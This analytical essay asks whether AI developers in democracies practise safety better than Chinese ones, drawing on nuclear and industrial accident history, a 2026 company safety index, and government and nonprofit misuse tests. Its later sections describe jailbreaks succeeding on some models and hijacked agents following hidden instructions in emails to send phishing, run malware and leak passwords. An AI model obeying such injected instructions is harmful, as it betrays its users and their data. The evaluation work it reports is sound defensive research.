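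No Soviet newspaper or legislator could have forced an end to the programme, which is a real difference between the two systems. But the United States gave up fairly little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value, the country already had nuclear weapons, and it made little sense for a superpower to develop a weapon that poor countries could copy. Nixon made no comparable offer about nuclear weapons. American openness had limits. The Army had sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, and residents learned of it only in the 1970s. In 1975 a Senate committee disclosed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

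American restraint also did not lead the Soviets to hold back. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, and the convention included no inspections that could have shown otherwise. This supports Amodei's doubts about relying on Beijing's word, but it supports verification at least as much as it supports a lead by democracies.

### Near misses with American nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan spent years obtaining secret records to study accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used them to test two theories. High-reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can almost eliminate serious accidents through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that complicated systems fail in ways nobody foresees, and that people who fear blame hide evidence that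 others could learn from.

Sagan concluded that the pessimistic theory fitted the evidence from the American nuclear arsenal better than the optimistic theory did. The arsenal should have been an easy case for the optimistic theory, because it had money and disciplined staff and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

Several of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because someone had loaded a test tape just as a satellite came over the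 horizon. Equipment or procedures meant to protect the country created the danger in the Duluth and New Jersey incidents.

Voters knew almost nothing about this, so they could not demand changes. Officers had good career reasons to keep quiet or to present a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. When a democratic government classifies a programme, it removes much of the scrutiny that the regime claim relies on.

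Sagan's evidence cannot show whether the Soviet arsenal was safer or more dangerous than the American one, because no one has had comparable access to Soviet records. Soviet leaders did keep many warheads apart from their missiles and bombers in the early Cold War, partly because they distrusted their own officers, which suggests that fear of a coup can also make an autocrat cautious.

### Counting accidents across countries

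A handful of cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare accident rates across many countries. In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins combined data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. They recorded whether each country had a technological disaster, such as an explosion, a chemical spill or a plane crash, in each year. An event counted if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led the government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help.

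For 1996 to 2016, the study also used an index of "voice and accountability", which covers free elections, free speech and a free press. A one-point increase, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with about 50 per cent higher odds of a technological disaster, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. For natural and technological disasters together, the odds were about 90 per cent higher, a statistically significant result. None of the study's six measures of governance significantly predicted technological disasters.

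A free press makes explosions harder to hide, so a link between press freedom and recorded explosions would probably not mean that press freedom causes them. Tselios and Tompkins list Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Syria among the countries with little political voice and few disasters, but a reporter who investigated a factory fire in any of them would take a serious risk. They suspect a problem with the governance data, but the disaster data seem at least as doubtful. Their method compares each country only with itself in other years, so it can detect what happens when a country becomes freer, but not whether Denmark is generally safer than Turkmenistan.

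Under-reporting could be very large. China's official count of deaths in industrial accidents in 2003 was 14,675, but some observers estimated about 120,000, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004). If the higher figure was right, officials counted roughly one death in eight. Disasters that kill many people at once are harder to conceal, but Chinese officials hid the toll of the 1975 Banqiao dam collapse, which killed tens of thousands, for more than a decade. Under-reporting makes autocracies look safer than they are, so the lack of a democratic advantage in the data is weak evidence against one, though it is not evidence that the advantage exists.

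Corruption has a clearer association with accidents in some studies. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that countries with dangerous roads also tend to have dangerous workplaces and airlines, and that corruption and poor education each predict this general tendency. Yamamura's *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (2013) analysed repeated observations of 98 countries and found that corruption raises the probability of such disasters, but Tselios and Tompkins found no significant effect. Corruption is also only loosely related to regime type. For example, Singapore has little corruption and limited political competition, while India has competitive elections and considerable corruption.

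Research on aviation has the same limitation. *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* (Faure and Cáceres Malachowski, 2025) examines accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and finds that politically unstable countries have worse aviation safety, but a dictatorship can also be politically stable. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* compares 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and finds fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with qualified directors and stable leadership. Resources and management therefore seem to matter for safety, and both vary widely within a country.

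Competition between countries may also matter. *Dying for Globalization?*, which covers 137 countries, links closer economic ties with the rest of the world to a higher risk of major industrial accidents. It attributes this to governments neglecting safety rules when they try to attract trade and investment.

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) comes closest to testing whether democracies handle dangerous technologies more safely. It finds that accident damage rises under sanctions only in countries that are not democracies. Sanctions reduce industrial activity, which lowers the risk of accidents, but they also reduce companies' revenue, so companies spend less on safety. A government can prevent those cuts by enforcing safety rules, and it has more reason to do so if voters can remove it.

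This is good evidence for the regime claim, but it raises a problem for the policy that Amodei and Anthropic recommend. Limits on chip sales resemble sanctions. If Chinese AI companies respond as sanctioned factories did, export controls would widen the American lead but also make Chinese development less safe. AI companies differ from chemical plants, and the controls restrict one input rather than all trade, so the effect may be small. But advocates of the controls should count it as a risk, since a loss of control over AI in China would affect other countries too.

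Coal mining shows how quickly an authoritarian government can reduce accidents when it wants to. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety*, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell to 228 in 2020, or 0.058 per million tons of coal. The organisation mainly credits mine closures and lower demand, and sees little evidence that operators became more careful. In 1907, more than 3,200 miners died in American coal mines, almost seven per million tons and over a hundred times the Chinese rate in 2020. The United States was already a democracy, but it was poorer and had worse machinery and weaker laws.

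### Two American races

Race framing means describing a technology's development as a contest between countries that one side must win. Two American weapons programmes show how this can distort a democracy's decisions.

The United States began the Manhattan Project because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, captured documents had shown Allied investigators that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that winter because the project had lost its original purpose. Almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

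The war with Japan was a new reason to continue, and many scientists thought it was enough. But the hurry affected safety. President Harry Truman wanted a result before he met Stalin at Potsdam, so the Army tested the first bomb in unsettled weather in New Mexico on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. It did not warn the people living downwind, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded.

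In the missile race of the late 1950s, democratic politics reinforced the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Air Force wanted more missiles, journalists published leaked estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower had reconnaissance photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he would not reveal secret intelligence to rebut the claim. Satellite images had largely disproved the gap by September 1961, but Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

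The Air Force rushed the first of these into service at Malmstrom, in Montana, during the Cuban crisis. Sagan found that the crews had improvised a way around a missing launch centre, which for a time left officers there physically able to launch missiles without authorisation. In both races, officials kept secret the information that would have shown the public where the race stood, and a democracy can correct a mistaken belief about its rival only if the people who know better are free to say so.

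### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The United States sometimes tried to make its rivals' weapons safer. In the early 1960s it developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. But when Chinese experts asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

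Political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined decisions like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the outcome depends heavily on how complicated the technology is. A government can share a simple idea by publishing it, but sharing a complex safety device requires engineers from both countries to work together at length, and they may reveal how their weapons work. Such transfers therefore depend on trust between the engineers, which takes years to build.

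Civilian nuclear cooperation was easier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China worked together on nuclear science, power, safety and security after the political opening of the 1970s. The United States led in all these fields, and China was eager to learn. This supports part of the democratic-lead argument, since a country that leads in safety has something worth sharing. But sharing also required low hostility between the two countries. They opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has since disrupted official engagement there, leaving experts to continue the discussions.

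If Ding is right, AI developers could share general methods for testing models fairly easily, even with a rival. Methods that require detailed access to a frontier model may matter most, but they would be much harder to share.

### From state programmes to private companies

Governments ran most of these programmes, but private companies build frontier AI in both the United States and China. Soviet ministries built, operated and supervised reactors, so an official who reported a fault was accusing the state. Chinese AI companies are more separate from their government, and it may find them easier to punish. The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese regulators will do.

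Three Mile Island is a closer precedent for American AI companies because a private utility ran the plant. But the utility operated under a licence from a regulator that could shut the plant down. The quick, full inquiry into the accident therefore supports the claim that democracies with a strong specialist regulator learn well from accidents, rather than the broader claim about democracies in general.

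The disaster at Bhopal, in India, shows how badly private development can go in a democracy. In December 1984 a pesticide plant majority-owned by Union Carbide, an American company, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Several safety systems were out of service. Union Carbide's inspectors had listed serious hazards in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had published warnings that the plant could destroy the city. India had a free press and elections, and the company answered to American courts and shareholders, but nobody made the plant safe in time.

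Outsiders can also detect a nuclear accident more easily than a failure in AI development. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. If a model deceives its testers inside a company's data centre, a neighbouring country has nothing comparable to measure, and the public depends on the company or its employees to report it.

American utilities improved their training and control rooms after an accident that killed nobody. AI developers could likewise learn from failures small enough to survive, but not from an irreversible loss of control.

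## How companies in different countries rate on safety practice

If democratic institutions make developers more careful, American and European companies should have better safety practices than Chinese ones. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition grades five American companies, three Chinese companies and one French company, Mistral.

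### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, handling of incidents, privacy and military work
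- Safety frameworks: the quality of a company's published rules
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- Information sharing: documentation, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who worked on several of the race models described earlier, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could have earned an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4 points,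 a C as 2 and an F as 0.

| Company | Home | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
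| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The best companies look good mainly in comparison with the others. None of the nine had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely inside the company for some time before outside testers finished their work. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

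The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", and points out that one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. That fairly describes the lowest-scoring companies, but the top four are all American, so a regional difference can't be ruled out without a closer look at the scores.

### How much regime explains

The six companies from democracies average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, which is consistent with the regime claim. But among American companies, Anthropic scores 2.01 points above xAI, while the American average is only 1.04 points above the Chinese average.

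Statisticians usually compare such differences by calculating how much of the variance a grouping accounts for. The nine scores average 1.27, and the squares of their distances from that average add up to 5.72. If every company had scored the average for its type of government, this sum would be 1.29. Type of government therefore accounts for 1.29 ÷ 5.72, or about 22 per cent, of the variance. Differences among the six companies in democracies account for another 76 per cent, and differences among the three Chinese companies account for the remaining 2 per cent.

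Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for nearly all of the gap between companies from democracies and Chinese companies. The other companies from democracies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies' 0.74.

Nine companies are too few to support firm conclusions in either direction. Ten of the 84 possible groups of three, including the Chinese one, average 0.74 or less. Even if regime had no connection with the scores, three companies picked at random would do this badly about one time in eight. The 22 per cent figure also depends heavily on which companies are included. It rises to 43 per cent without Mistral and falls to 13 per cent without DeepSeek.

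The institute chose the nine companies mainly by their rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their record of investment, and it wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. The nine do not include Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 later came close to the best American models, or ByteDance, Microsoft and Amazon. Because the nine were not chosen at random, the percentages may not hold for the industry.

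A company's safety practices can also change while its type of government stays the same. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed framework and run more tests. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and said that its risk assessment had "gaping holes". Both companies are American, so their type of government cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions.

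### Leaders and followers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades, and they also had the most capable models. The simplest alternative to explaining the grades by regime is that leading companies take more care than those trying to catch up. The three leaders average 2.32 and the six followers 0.75, and this split accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. That figure makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because the line between leaders and followers happens to fall at the widest gap in the scores. But regimes can be compared only among the followers, where they differ by just 0.03 points.

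There are good reasons to expect followers to do less about safety. In the race models, a team that is behind cuts precautions to catch up, whatever its government. Followers also tend to have less money, and some precautions cost the same for everyone. Scott Alexander estimated that tests of catastrophic capabilities would cost $25 million, which is trivial beside the cost of the largest models but would add 5 per cent for a company that spends $500 million on a model. Chinese developers are also short of chips, so running safety tests leaves them fewer for training the next model. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage as a chief constraint on their progress.

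A company that trails its competitors also has some excuse for testing less, because they have already released comparable models and seen what happened. The excuse is weaker for a company that publishes open weights, because it cannot withdraw them if the models turn out not to be comparable.

Resources alone do not explain the scores. Meta and xAI have some of the world's largest data centres, far beyond what Z.ai can afford, yet Z.ai scores above xAI and not far below Meta. Mistral is a better test of the effect of position because it is a follower with modest resources in a democracy. It came last, although the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States. The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

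A company's position in the AI race doesn't fully explain its safety practices either. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before it took the lead, when its models were well behind OpenAI's. People who had worried publicly about the dangers of advanced AI founded all three leading companies, and this may have shaped the companies' practices more than their position did. But Elon Musk had also warned about AI for years before founding xAI, so a worried founder doesn't guarantee good safety practices.

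All three leaders in the index are American, so it cannot show whether they are careful because they are ahead or because of something about the United States. If being ahead makes companies more careful, a Chinese leader would probably become more careful too, which would support the margin claim and weaken the regime claim. If the cause is something about the United States, a Chinese leader might behave just as DeepSeek did in this index. The index does suggest that democratic government is not enough to make companies careful, since Meta, xAI and Mistral are also based in democracies.

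A supporter of a democratic lead could reply that the leading companies' grades matter, not the averages. In 2026 the three leading companies had the best grades, and if DeepSeek overtook them, a company with a failing grade would be building the most dangerous models. This reply is strong, and it holds whatever the reason for the three companies' better grades. But it is an argument for keeping particular companies ahead. It gives just as much reason to worry about xAI overtaking Anthropic, which export controls would not prevent.

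### What companies promised in Seoul

Grades depend on reviewers' judgement, and a simpler check is whether companies keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese signatories were Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

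The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Nine are American, and the others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that companies around the world had a mixed record of keeping their pledge to publish a framework, but that none of the Chinese signatories had kept it. Z.ai, one of those signatories, still had no framework in July 2026, and neither did Mistral, which had also signed.

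This is better evidence for the regime claim than the index's overall scores, since every company made the same promise and writing a framework takes few resources. But Mistral broke the promise in a democracy, and G42 kept it in a monarchy with no political parties. G42 had a strong reason to meet American expectations, because it depends on American chips and Microsoft has invested heavily in it. Chinese companies have much less to gain from doing so, since the US government is trying to cut them off from advanced chips.

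Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed safety commitments in December 2024, drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these very similar to the international commitments. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. One of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic". The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further that summer and published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. This shows that Chinese politics does not prevent a developer from publishing such a framework, though the laboratory is not a commercial competitor at the frontier.

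Having a framework is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives ratings of the twelve frameworks by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management and supplied the index's four indicators for this domain. The companies that kept their promise have a median score of 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent. The update to the International AI Safety Report adds that companies' implementation is mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify it.

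Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened the pause commitments in their frameworks, which are promises to stop if a model crosses a danger threshold. Chinese companies without a framework had no such promise, so having a framework makes less difference now than it did in 2024.

### What companies publish

Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the top 13 Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

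In a larger count that appeared in October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for only 31 of them. Only nine had results available by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

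The figures of 3.6 per cent and 3 in 13 measure different things, so the lower one does not necessarily show worse practice. One company can release dozens of versions of a model, many of them small, and a single report on the largest would leave the rest without results. The 3.6 per cent count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any company published tests for dangerous capabilities. It includes no American companies, and a fair comparison would need the same count for Meta and Google, which have also released hundreds of minor models. The nine results by launch day are harder to excuse, because they are the total for all nine companies over more than five years.

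SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may test models without publishing the results. An anonymous source has said that DeepSeek does this when it tests for dangerous capabilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post by a co-author of a paper on Chinese regulation, mentions this claim and puts the chance that DeepSeek runs tests as good as the best at less than one in five. The post also says that DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in 2025 with no documented safety testing.

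The paper itself, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), describes the difference more mildly: Western laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge these practices but have not adopted them systematically.

On broader measures of openness, companies from the same country differ widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford started in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about data, computing power, risks and use. According to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index Report, the average score fell from 58 to 40 as major developers disclosed less about their training data and the size of their models. The average is a weak guide to the trend, because the companies and questions changed between editions. In the December 2025 edition, American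 companies had both the highest score, 95 for IBM, and the lowest, 14 for xAI and Midjourney. That 81-point spread within one country suggests that nationality predicts little about how much a company discloses.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for open-weight models. It searched model cards, the documents developers publish alongside models, for words related to safety. Whether a card included such words depended more on who had developed the model than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. The cards often contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. The study compared developers rather than countries, so it cannot show that country is irrelevant, but it suggests that each company largely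 decides for itself what to disclose.

### Do the ratings measure safety or disclosure?

All of these measures depend heavily on published documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practices. Chinese companies could reasonably object that they answer to regulators, who may require an assessment before a product launches but do not ask companies to describe their safety practices online. On this view, companies score higher on the index for following Western customs.

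Some of the indicators support the objection. In the information-sharing domain, companies gain credit for reporting to a process run by the G7, of which China is not a member, and for signing a European Union code. They also gain credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. None of the 37 indicators rewards a company for publishing a model's weights, although doing so allows anyone to test the model independently.

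The institute has tried to correct for the difference. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, with a summary for each domain, explaining that voluntary standards and even draft rules can influence companies in China. The seven-member panel also includes one Chinese reviewer, Yi Zeng, but one reviewer cannot change an average much. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether he rated Chinese companies differently from his colleagues.

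The guide seems to have had more effect. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also found that Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting set a higher minimum standard on some indicators than Western companies face. Without this credit for regulation, the Chinese average would be lower, and Meta, xAI and Mistral would be ahead by more than 0.03 points.

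A measure of how careful a company is by choice should exclude that credit. But the regime claim is about what political institutions make companies do, so the comparison should include rules imposed by an authoritarian government. The reviewers were not very impressed with those rules as a plan for more advanced AI, and described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity".

The grades for current harms provide a rough check on the effect of disclosure, because they rely less on what companies say about themselves and more on outsiders' benchmarks and documented incidents. Converted to points, the letter grades average about 1.4 for the Chinese companies, 1.2 for the six companies from democracies, and 0.2 for Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Chinese companies' deficit therefore disappears in the domain where disclosure matters least. The difference between 1.4 and 1.2 is too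 small to be meaningful because the letter grades are rounded, but rounding doesn't explain the large gap between the Chinese companies and Meta, xAI and Mistral.

This domain has its own bias, which favours Chinese companies. Reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta partly because of lawsuits and press reports about harm to users, including suicides. They marked down xAI for reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. Courts and newspapers can expose such cases more easily in a democracy, as they can industrial accidents. The reviewers also warned that passing the benchmarks shows little more than basic functionality.

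Chinese testing has also had different priorities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, regularly tests Chinese models. It works with the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In a report summarised by AI Safety in China, the academy observed that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious use, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A company can therefore test its model extensively without learning whether it would help someone make a weapon.

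The objection is therefore partly right. The ratings probably understate how much testing Chinese companies do, and they cannot distinguish a company that tests in private from one that doesn't test. But a pathogen is equally dangerous in every country, and testing whether a model can help create one is not just a Western custom. Chinese institutions increasingly agree. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for many of the same dangers as British and American evaluators, using software from the British government's AI institute. In February 2026 the academy added frontier risks to its benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported.

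The institute could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. This gap in the index matters more for the margin claim, since a stolen model eliminates the lead.

### Changes since the index

In November 2026, DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation and gave up control over the results, a practice the index's reviewers had found lacking almost everywhere. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings and that the two sides agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It judged the model's capabilities less dangerous than those of the best proprietary and open-weight models. It also judged the model much safer than its predecessor,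 but poorly protected against deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

By the index's standards, these terms compare well with those of some leading American companies. Reviewers had complained that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about testers' freedom to publish. But DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI, and gave it only the access an ordinary customer has, which limits what an evaluator can discover. The timing was also poor, because evaluation of an open-weight model matters most before release. The model's name suggests a version from 13 August, but the results became public on 26 November.

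Other Chinese companies have also changed their practices. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September and October that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. China's AI regulator began warning about loss of control and biological risks at about the same time. The companies may be responding to their government or behaving more like leading companies as their models approach the frontier, and either can happen outside a democracy.

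## How the models behave when tested

Outsiders can often test a model whether or not its developer cooperates, which avoids the main problem with company ratings. If Chinese developers test their models as thoroughly as American developers do but publish less, their models should behave about as well.

### How a misuse test works

A tester writes requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network, and sends them to the model being tested. Another AI model usually grades the answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests the tested model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share it answers.

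Most recent models refuse plainly malicious requests, so testers also use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, describes a typical method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI uses 30 requests about cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, because much hacking knowledge is also useful for defence. It then tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the results for whichever works best. It also measures how much relevant detail the answers contain, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless.

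A refusal can come from the model's training or from separate filters that the developer runs around the model, so a model can refuse far less often when the filters are off. SecureBio, a biological risk research group, tested OpenAI's latest flagship before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters.

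A model with a high refusal rate may be refusing safe requests too, so SecureBio's biology test includes harmless questions among its 542 prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless questions in October and about 57 per cent in early November. A model's responses to the same prompts can also vary from day to day, so small gaps between models mean little.

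### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

CAISI also tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could be hijacked. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

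An earlier test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania produced similar results. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's original R1 failed to block any of 50 jailbreak prompts, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26 per cent of them. But Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed to block 96 per cent, which made it almost as easy to jailbreak as R1.

DeepSeek had still not fixed the problem in spring 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested its V4 Pro model in *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons. One attack took about 15 minutes and reused, without changes, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier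 DeepSeek model.

This is some of the clearest evidence of carelessness by a Chinese developer. Checking whether a published jailbreak still works takes almost no computing power or effort, so a shortage of chips doesn't excuse skipping it, though it might excuse a company for not inventing better safeguards.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did much better in CAISI's tests. It refused most malicious cyberattack requests, even under the best public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's automated search for new attacks broke it sooner than it broke the closed American models, but later than it broke other open-weight models.

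The results were worse when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a task to carry out without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI asked it to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for ten known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and it never refused. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

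Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no more reluctant to write exploits. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested it jointly in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out within a few months of each other, from companies under the same government and American chip controls. One resisted public jailbreaks fairly well, and the other hardly resisted them at all. The testers used different requests and attacks, so the results are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference between the companies.

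### Are the comparisons fair?

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the Chinese and American models differently. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters, but it used the American models through their developers' services, with the filters on. CAISI says each setup matches what a user would get, since GLM-5.2 comes without filters when downloaded. But the test cannot show whether American developers train their models better or just use better filters.

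TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights in 2025, so DeepSeek's own service might have been safer than the models CAISI tested. Struppek and colleagues' test largely rules this out, because they carried out all their attacks through DeepSeek's official service and any filters there did not stop the attacks.

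The choice of American models is a bigger problem. CAISI compared DeepSeek and Z.ai only with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best overall scores in the AI Safety Index. It left out xAI's Grok and all models from Google and Meta. Comparing China's leading models with those of America's most careful companies will exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Its first edition tested four American models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. In July 2026, then, an attacker could cheaply get round the safeguards of some American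 models and didn't need a Chinese one.

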